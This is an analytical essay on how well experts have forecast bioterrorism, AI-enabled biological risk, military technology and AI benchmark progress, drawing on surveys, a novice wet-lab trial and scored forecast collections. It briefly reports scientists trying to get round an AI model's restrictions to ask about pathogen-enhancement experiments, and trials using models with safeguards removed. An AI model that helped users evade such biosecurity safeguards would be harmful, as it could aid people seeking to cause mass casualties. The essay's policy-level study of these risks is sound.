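Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium that only states have managed to produce, but biological weapons need no such material. In 2001 someone killed five people in the United States by mailing letters that contained deadly bacteria, and many officials then expected terrorists to attempt a much larger attack. Some gave a probability and a date, and those dates have passed without a major biological attack by terrorists. More recently, researchers have asked whether AI could help people without the necessary skill make a biological weapon. Experts' forecasts have already overestimated AI's help in some cases and underestimated it in others.

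### The Lugar survey and the 2008 commission

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), US senator Richard Lugar asked 132 security specialists about future attacks, and 85 replied. The median estimate of the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because some experts gave very high figures, including four who put the ten-year risk at 97% or more. No such attack is known to have happened by early 2015, when the ten years ended. Lugar had warned that he did not mean the survey to be a scientific poll.

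The Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism made a bolder forecast in *World at Risk*, a December 2008 report requested by the US Congress. The commission thought that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013". It also thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

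Discover's headline, *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says*, overstated the commission's forecast, which also covered nuclear attacks. If the commission put the chance of any attack at 51% and thought a biological attack only slightly likelier than a nuclear one, its estimate for a biological attack could have been little more than 25%, or even less if the forecast also included chemical weapons. The Washington Times (2008) took the forecast to cover only nuclear and biological weapons.

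Nobody carried out the kind of attack the commission feared, but two events in April 2013 could fit the wording of its forecast. Someone posted letters containing a biological toxin to President Barack Obama and a senator, and nobody fell ill. Prosecutors also charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, a term that covers ordinary bombs in American law. Counting either event as a success would make the forecast almost worthless, so it is fairer to call the forecast a miss.

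The forecast was qualified with the word "unless", so the miss could be excused if governments had acted with great urgency. But the commission's members evidently did not think governments had done so by January 2010, when the commission repeated its forecast and gave the US government a failing grade for its readiness to respond quickly to a biological attack.

### What a decade without an attack can prove

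In December 2009 a post on Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about weapons policy, suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid. This is a mistake, because if an expert correctly gives an attack a 10% chance, then nine times out of ten there should be no attack.

Forecasts made with near certainty are easier to refute. In 2005 Senator William Frist called a biological attack within ten years "inevitable", and he was wrong. An expert who put the risk at 97% would have given only a 3% chance to a decade without such an attack, like 2005–15.

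Evidence against a moderate probability builds up slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives a 32.6% chance of an attack within ten years, the average in Lugar's survey, and another gives 2%. If we start out thinking each is equally likely to be right, a decade without an attack raises the probability that the second is right only from 50% to 59%. Five independent forecasts of this kind, all followed by no attack, would raise it to 87%.

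Forecasts are seldom independent. Lugar's experts also gave average ten-year probabilities of 29.2% for a nuclear attack and 39.8% for an attack with a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material. Neither happened. If these two risks and the risk of a biological attack were independent, and the averages were correct, there was a 29% chance of avoiding all three. If the risks share causes, such as the strength of terrorist groups, that chance is higher.

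The survey's forecasts of new nuclear states are a better test because they are counts. The median answer was two new states in five years, four in ten and six in twenty. Only North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, became a nuclear state in those twenty years. The ten-year forecast therefore has an error ratio of 0.25 and the twenty-year one about 0.17, much like the older forecasts of nuclear proliferation. Together with the absence of the attacks the group forecast, this suggests that it tended to overestimate danger. But a true risk of 5% or 10% per decade of a major biological attack would fit the record about as well as a risk near zero.

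Careless retelling can also make a forecast look worse than it was. A passage quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), an American research laboratory, presents the survey's 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, but Lugar had asked about an explosion anywhere in the world.

### A million casualties by 2020

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 on whether a much larger disaster would happen. Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The science writer Matt Ridley quotes Rees as reasoning that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological catastrophe.

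COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties in 2020. Rees was therefore right if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan rather than spreading to people from animals. The German broadcaster DW reports that there is still no consensus on the virus's origin, although the CIA judged in January 2025 that a laboratory leak was more likely.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win the bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker won under this rule, which they applied using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2020) that closed with the answer "No" in January 2025.

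Before the deadline, Pinker (2024) conceded in *Betting men* that winning the bet would not resolve the scientific question. He won, although he had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6 and so thought Ridley was probably right about the facts. The rule also favoured Pinker, because an agency that said nothing counted as a "No". Ridley, who believes in a laboratory leak, had expected most of the agencies to stay silent.

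The forecast is therefore not a clear failure. But even if the virus came from a laboratory, that would support only part of Rees's reasoning. He worried about accidents, but also about "individual weirdos" with dangerous abilities, and the Wuhan researchers were professionals at a well-equipped institute.

### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Two cases that came to light from about 1990 onward contradicted simple ideas about how hard biological weapons are to make. In the first, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected a violation, especially after an accidental release from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but they greatly underestimated the programme. They began to understand its size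 only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

Analysts who judged the Soviet effort by the treaty, or by the absence of attacks, would have greatly underestimated what could be built. The weapons did little harm compared with what they could have done, because as far as anyone knows the Soviet Union never used them in a war.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had surprisingly little success with biological weapons, given that it had a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone or made anyone ill. The cult had more success with a chemical weapon, a nerve gas that it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

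According to Discover, the 2008 commission acknowledged that terrorists lacked the technical ability to make biological weapons but thought they could easily acquire it by recruiting scientists. Aum had recruited scientists, and they still failed, which is strong evidence that acquiring the ability this way is not easy. One failure does not prove that the next group would fail too, particularly since the cult was a chaotic place to do research.

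Written knowledge probably does not explain the difference between the two cases, because much basic microbiology was available to both. The Soviet programme also had experienced teams that could practise for years and learn from their mistakes. Much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing the work and find hard to put into words. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who already had that skill.

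A calculation with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the right information, a 5% chance of mastering the laboratory work, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 20% chance of causing mass casualties with the result. If the attacker needs all four, the overall chance is 0.1%. Perfect information would raise it to 0.2%, while help that raised the chance of mastering the laboratory work to 50% would raise it to 1%. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, discussed below, also argues that knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs.

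The attacker must also want to do it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who heads a research organisation on long-term risks, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism and that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI could supply the missing expertise. In Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels about AI* (2026), Annie Jacobsen, who has written a book about an imagined biological war, says the threshold for entry is already "extremely low", a view that is hard to reconcile with Aum's experience.

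### What experts expected from AI

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews the first studies of whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, give people useful information for a biological attack. In 2023 Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little training. But they did not compare LLMs with an internet search. Researchers at the RAND Corporation then randomly assigned 45 participants to groups with internet access, some of which also had an LLM, and asked them to plan an attack. The plans made with an LLM did not score significantly higher. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work.

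For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Both groups estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

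The experts then estimated the same risk assuming that an AI model had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median estimate rose to 1.5%. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions, which 57 virologists helped to write, about practical laboratory problems. Most survey participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

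The experts had therefore predicted a date at least five years too late. Their conditional forecast of a 1.5% risk may not hold now that the condition has been met, because forecasters may interpret a result differently once it happens. Someone who thinks a result is years away may take its early arrival as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in every respect. If a model then passes the test but is still of little use in a laboratory, the same person may decide that the test was a poor measure.

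The institute's next survey somewhat supports this reading. It began after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's result. The definition of the disaster was also slightly broader, which should have raised the estimate, because an outbreak that caused a trillion dollars of damage counted even if it killed fewer people.

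In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A forecast of harm therefore depends on policy as well as on what the models can do.

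### A trial with 153 novices

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a direct test of practical skill. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, with all the materials they needed and very little instruction. The novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

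For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results. The last column of the table divides the second forecast by the first.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with LLMs | Implied gain from LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 times |
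| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the virologists' forecasts imply the smallest benefit from LLMs, so they came closest on that question. That may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists, and dividing one median by another only roughly shows what each person believed.

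The trial tests some of these forecasts better than others. Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded, as did five of the 76 without. If the true success rate with LLMs had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million, so that forecast was clearly too high. The trial gives a much less certain estimate of how much LLMs help. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without. LLMs could have made novices much less successful or more than twice as successful, and a trial of this size could easily have missed it.

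Hong and colleagues later combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from roughly 0.7 to 2.6, which includes no benefit. Even a 1.4-fold gain could matter because the tasks form a sequence, and over three independent tasks it would compound to about 2.7. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next anyway.

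### From skill to harm

Experts in the same field expected AI to do well on the virology test later than it did, then overestimated how much LLMs would help people in the laboratory. These errors are compatible because the test measured the model alone, while the trial measured what people could do with it. Even if a model can choose the best answer to a written question, a novice still has to know what to ask, notice when something has gone wrong and carry out the advice by hand.

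Neither measured an epidemic. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters expected risk to rise much less than proportionally with laboratory skill. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median estimate for 2028 would rise to 0.7%, about twice as high as before. After learning the actual result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

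*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts a gain in skill into expected deaths. If AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a dangerous virus, and a study of the other steps in an attack also found a significant effect, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That figure assumes an average of nearly two million deaths per epidemic, which a laboratory trial cannot check. The paper describes all the forecasts as highly uncertain.

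### Newer models

The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Results on written tests have been mixed: GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on one test of laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%, but leading models far outperform virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

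Mother Jones reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which foreign scientists tried to get round the restrictions on its model Claude to ask about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic refused to answer and closed their accounts, but noted that their motives may have been harmless, since such research can also help to develop vaccines. The cases do not show how useful the answers would have been. They also involve trained scientists, and results from a trial of novices are weak evidence of how much AI could help someone who already has laboratory skill.

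Forecasters expect slow progress among novices. After seeing the 2025 results, the median participant in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of novices would succeed with LLMs in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat with 153 people could detect a fivefold gain but would probably miss a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had.

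## Large collections of scored forecasts

Most of the forecasts in the preceding sections are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often forecasters are wrong in general. Measuring that requires gathering many forecasts, including the dull ones, and scoring them all by the same rule. A few researchers have done this for technology forecasts made a decade or more ahead. The share they scored as correct ranges from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in their scoring rules.

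### How failures become famous

*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) begins with two familiar examples of bad forecasting. The first is Vannevar Bush's 1945 statement about intercontinental missiles, which was too vague to be clearly false. In the second, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, "is said to have predicted" in 1943 that the world would need about five computers.

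Kott is right to be cautious about Watson, because nobody has found a record of him saying this. IBM's explanation is that people garbled a remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr. In 1953 the son told shareholders that the company had expected orders for five of its new computers on a sales trip and got 18. If that is the source, the prediction was originally a sales estimate for one model, and it was too low by a factor of 3.6.

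People retell such stories because they are funny. Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts and 760 come true. If writers repeat one in ten of the failures but only one in 200 of the successes, readers will see 24 failures and about four successes, and will think that experts are nearly always wrong.

People who believe in forecasting select their examples too. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), wrote that most arguments he had seen on either side relied on a few striking cases.

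### Eighty-one claims about 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army study, a war novel and a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. They excluded vague statements and everything about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and reduced the rest to 81 short claims. One was that some tank shells would be laser-guided.

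Ten senior US Army scientists scored the claims from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had proved a finished system in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. It did not have to be common or to have affected a war.

The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also give two more generous figures: 81% of the claims scored at least a half, and 89% concerned research that had advanced and was still under way. A claim about a weapon that did not yet work could pass this last test as long as someone was still making progress on the weapon. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. But if a claim must score more than a half to count as accurate, only 59 of the 81 claims pass, or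 73%.

| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in sight | 0.50 |

The first three groups, which mostly concern information, averaged 0.87, while the other four averaged 0.65, possibly because computers and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and better for decades and forecasters could extend a trend they already saw.

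The lowest score is less informative than it looks because four of the nine claims in that group form two contradictory pairs. One source predicted that aircraft would carry powerful lasers, and another predicted that they would not. The other two claims contradict each other in the same way about electromagnetic guns. In each pair, one claim was almost certain to be right and the other wrong, so the four would have averaged about a half whatever happened.

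The forecasters often said only that a technology was possible if research went well. Kott and Perconti rewrote such statements as plain predictions that it would exist, so the scores cannot show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Some predictions were also very easy to get right, such as that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. A more serious problem is that failing to mention a technology did not lower a forecaster's score. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and consider such an omission as serious as a false prediction.

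### The same forecast under different rules

A 2013 study by Fye, Mullins and two colleagues found that 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were correct, compared with 38–39% of shorter-term forecasts. Kott and Perconti explain that each forecast gave a year for an event and counted as correct only if it was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. If a forecast made in 1990 predicted an event for 2010, the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016.

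If the technology had appeared in 1998, this rule would have counted the forecast as wrong because the technology came too early, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as right because the technology existed by the target date. The scores of 14% and 76% therefore do not show that military forecasters are better than others.

A forecast's score can depend on the scoring method. Open Philanthropy quotes a prediction from 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The prediction is wrong if it has to match the stated number in the stated year. It is right under the 30% rule, because it was off by five years, which is 18% of the 28 years between 1972 and 2000. A third method compares the actual and predicted rises from the 1972 level of about 327. These were about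 43 and 53 parts per million, which gives an error ratio of 0.8.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study from Mullins that focused on long-range forecasts. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which produced odd verdicts in many cases. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

Richard Albright also used a demanding rule when he assessed 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had named in 1967 as very likely by 2000. He asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and counted it as accurate if the ratings averaged 2 ("Okay") or better. One doubtful judge could make a forecast fail, since seven ratings of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" (3) average 2.125.

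*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts on the list were right. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern for the 1990s.

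Kahn and Wiener also gave a rough level of confidence, which is rare. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. A second list contained 25 "less likely" innovations, described as even bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning a probability between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they considered each item on the first list more than 83% likely. If so, they were hugely overconfident. This reading is open to doubt because their book also says that it does not try to predict the future, but even 65% confidence would have been too high.

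### O'Hanlon grades his own forecasts

In a book published in 2000, O'Hanlon predicted how fast each of 29 technologies would advance by 2020. He doubted the "revolution in military affairs" that many American strategists expected in the 1990s, in which rapid progress in many technologies at once would transform war. He classed progress as "moderate" if a technology improved by at most about 20%, "high" if it improved by 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" if it let armed forces do important things that had been impossible before.

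O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, went back and graded these predictions.

| Progress forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Forecast confirmed in 2018 | Forecast revised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 to high |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 to moderate, 1 to revolutionary |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |

By his own grading, O'Hanlon was right about 19 of the 29 technologies, and in a companion paper (O'Hanlon 2018) he describes the thrust of his estimates as "mostly correct". But someone who had rated all 29 "moderate" would have been right about 24. That forecaster would have missed all three revolutionary technologies (computer hardware, software and robotics), whereas O'Hanlon foresaw the first two. A simple hit rate counts a correct prediction that fuels would hardly change the same as a correct prediction of the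 advance of computers, though computers did far more to change what armed forces could do.

The grades also depend on the grader's judgment. O'Hanlon reports that infrared detectors had become up to 100 times as sensitive and that new fighter engines typically had twice the thrust of the previous generation. He graded progress in both fields as moderate, although a doubling would be high by his own definition. His review also does not provide independent support for Kott and Perconti's result, because more of their claims came from his book than from any other source.

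O'Hanlon names robotics and cybersecurity as his main failures. He had expected much better computers, but he examined the technologies one by one and underestimated what small computers would do for drones. The wars after 2001 then gave the US military urgent reasons to use drones. He also did not foresee how vulnerable to hacking the same computers would make modern weapons. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most important development of the period, but it was not one of his 29 technologies, so it does not count against him in the table.

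O'Hanlon's arguments from physics held up better. Some enthusiasts had claimed that new sensors would expose submarines. He replied that light and most radio waves cannot travel more than 100 to 200 metres through water, and that sonar was already a mature technology. Submarines were still hard to find in 2018.

### Is the record good or bad?

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy covers several of these studies and concludes that it is hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how reliable. Judges have to decide what such words meant when they already know what happened. Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

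Muehlhauser also complains that the studies have no baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken when the experts made their forecasts. Without one, nobody can tell whether expertise made the forecasts more accurate. Most forecasters had no reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts, so they may not have tried very hard to be accurate.

One of the studies allows a crude comparison with chance. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would get at least that many right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something. But beating chance is a low standard, as O'Hanlon's table shows.

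Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (2022). He asked a research consultancy, Arb Research, to score predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought seriously about future technology but were not famous for having been right about it. Karnofsky wrote that "they weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

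The programmer Dan Luu disagreed after checking old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he considers the record "overall quite bad" and treats it as evidence against current attempts to help the distant future by predicting it.

Karnofsky and Luu looked at different people. Neither group represents forecasters in general, because novelists and professional futurists become famous for interesting ideas, whether or not these come true. Karnofsky asks whether predictions are good enough to take seriously, while Luu asks whether they are good enough to guide long-term plans. A forecaster who is right half the time might therefore meet Karnofsky's standard but not Luu's.

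### Nuclear proliferation over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has avoided many of these problems by asking experts for probabilities of clearly defined events. In his earlier work, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance for events about five years away. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) made accurate forecasting easier by focusing on things that seldom change. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would shift within 5, 10 and 25 years.

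A common measure of such forecasts is *AUC*. For nuclear proliferation, it is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons than to a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing scores 0.5, as does giving every country the same probability, and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation. Border changes were harder to predict, and specialists had no advantage there.

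These scores are excellent for such distant forecasts. The researchers think the questions were probably fairly easy and the experts unusually good. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988, so one or two surprises would have changed the scores considerably.

The scores are compatible with the long record of exaggerated forecasts of proliferation, because AUC measures only how well a forecaster ranks countries. McNamara's 1963 list of possible nuclear states was four times too long, but he rated the two that did get the bomb highest for motivation, which gives those ratings a perfect AUC of 1.

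### Optimism about American weapons

People who need money for a weapon have an extra reason to be optimistic about it. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes several American projects that fell short of their supporters' claims. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of a planned missile defence system. The Army opened one site in 1975 and closed it within months. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun before cancelling it in 2021. O'Hanlon had correctly predicted that armies and air forces would not have such guns by 2020.

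Lin attributes this optimism partly to ordinary biases, such as paying more attention to favourable evidence, and partly to the military's "can-do" culture. Programme managers also know that they may lose their budget if they admit problems. Outsiders cannot tell whether a manager believes the optimistic forecast, so they have to discount it either way.

Officials can also judge a weapon correctly but misjudge the enemy's response. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and many policymakers expected to keep this advantage for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles, which could carry more warheads.

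According to Lin, people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, a pattern known as Amara's law. Satellite navigation fits the long-run part of this pattern. In 1977 government auditors criticised the American GPS project because its military users had not formally established that they needed it, and US forces now worry that they depend on GPS too much.

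But Lin chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so they are no better than the Watson story as evidence of how often forecasters are wrong. Amara's law is also hard to test unless someone says in advance how long the short run lasts, because otherwise people can say of any disappointing weapon that its main effects are still to come.

### From existence to maximum effect

Hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, count as a success or a failure depending on the rule used to score forecasts. Kott and Perconti judge a forecast by whether engineers can build the technology, so they would mark a forecast of the missiles' arrival as correct, since Russia has fired them at Ukraine. Lin, who is concerned with what a weapon achieves in war, treats them as an example of excessive optimism, because supporters promised a revolution in warfare and the missiles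 have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic ones.

The large collections mostly score forecasts of whether a capability will appear, and sometimes when. They seldom score forecasts of how much damage it could do. None of Kott and Perconti's 81 claims gives a maximum number of deaths, and their collection leaves out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for which that number matters most.

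Kott argues that numerical performance may be even easier to forecast than new features. He studied weapons from the longbow to the tank and calculated how much kinetic energy each could direct at a target in a given time, relative to its own mass. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. A forecaster in 1830 who expected the old trend to continue until 2015 would have predicted an eightfold increase. The new trend gives a roughly 5,000-fold increase, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 600. The curve covers only weapons fired directly at a target, so it leaves out the nuclear bomb.

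Some of this evidence applies to forecasts of limits. An estimate of what engineers will build in twenty years deserves more trust if it extends a steady, visible trend, particularly in computing. Limits that follow from well-tested physics, such as the limit on seeing through seawater, also deserve trust. Specialists may be able to say which of several dangers is most likely to grow, even if they exaggerate all of them. O'Hanlon's experience suggests that the biggest surprises may come from combinations of technologies, which forecasters will miss if they consider each technology separately.

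An accuracy of 76% does not mean that a stated limit has a 24% chance of being too low, because the studies did not sample limits. Even if someone sampled ten limits and all had held for twenty years, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in four.

A hit rate also ignores the size of the misses. Suppose a forecaster is within a factor of two 95 times out of 100, and too low by a factor of a thousand the other five times. The forecaster is 95% accurate by a common standard, but someone planning for the worst case needs to know about the five misses.

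A better collection would record the largest effect that each forecaster thought possible, with a date and a probability, and compare it with what happened. The yield forecasts for Operation Castle come close, but there were only six. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters for the probability of global catastrophes, though nobody will be able to check most of the answers for decades.

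## Forecasts of what AI systems could do

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best record so far of AI forecasts that have been scored. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, including several about AI, and the participants had underestimated AI's progress. Other forecasters have overestimated it, for example by promising self-driving cars years too early.

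### The tournament's first results

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and subject experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Among other things, they predicted AI's scores on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. Participants also predicted when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

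The table shows the probability each group assigned to what actually happened. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
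| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended heavily on progress in large language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If we count them as one, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of about 2.5, the ratio of the two groups' averages. If the outcomes were independent, the factor would be about 65, because the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

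The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, such as climate technology, so they were not sceptical about technology in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, giving error ratios of about 0.03 and 0.02.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The result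 combines all subjects, so it does not prove that extending the trend would have predicted the AI scores.

Trend lines have worked for AI before, though. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call this an exception among mostly poor forecasts of AI. They suggest that other forecasters did worse because they tried to predict vague targets, such as "machine intelligence", that had no scale like chess ratings.

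The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserved more trust. Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-term risks, including human extinction. The experts' better record on the AI questions is therefore little reason to prefer their estimates of catastrophe.

### More forecasts that were too low

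Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks in contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, they expected AI to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark, but it scored 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

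The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

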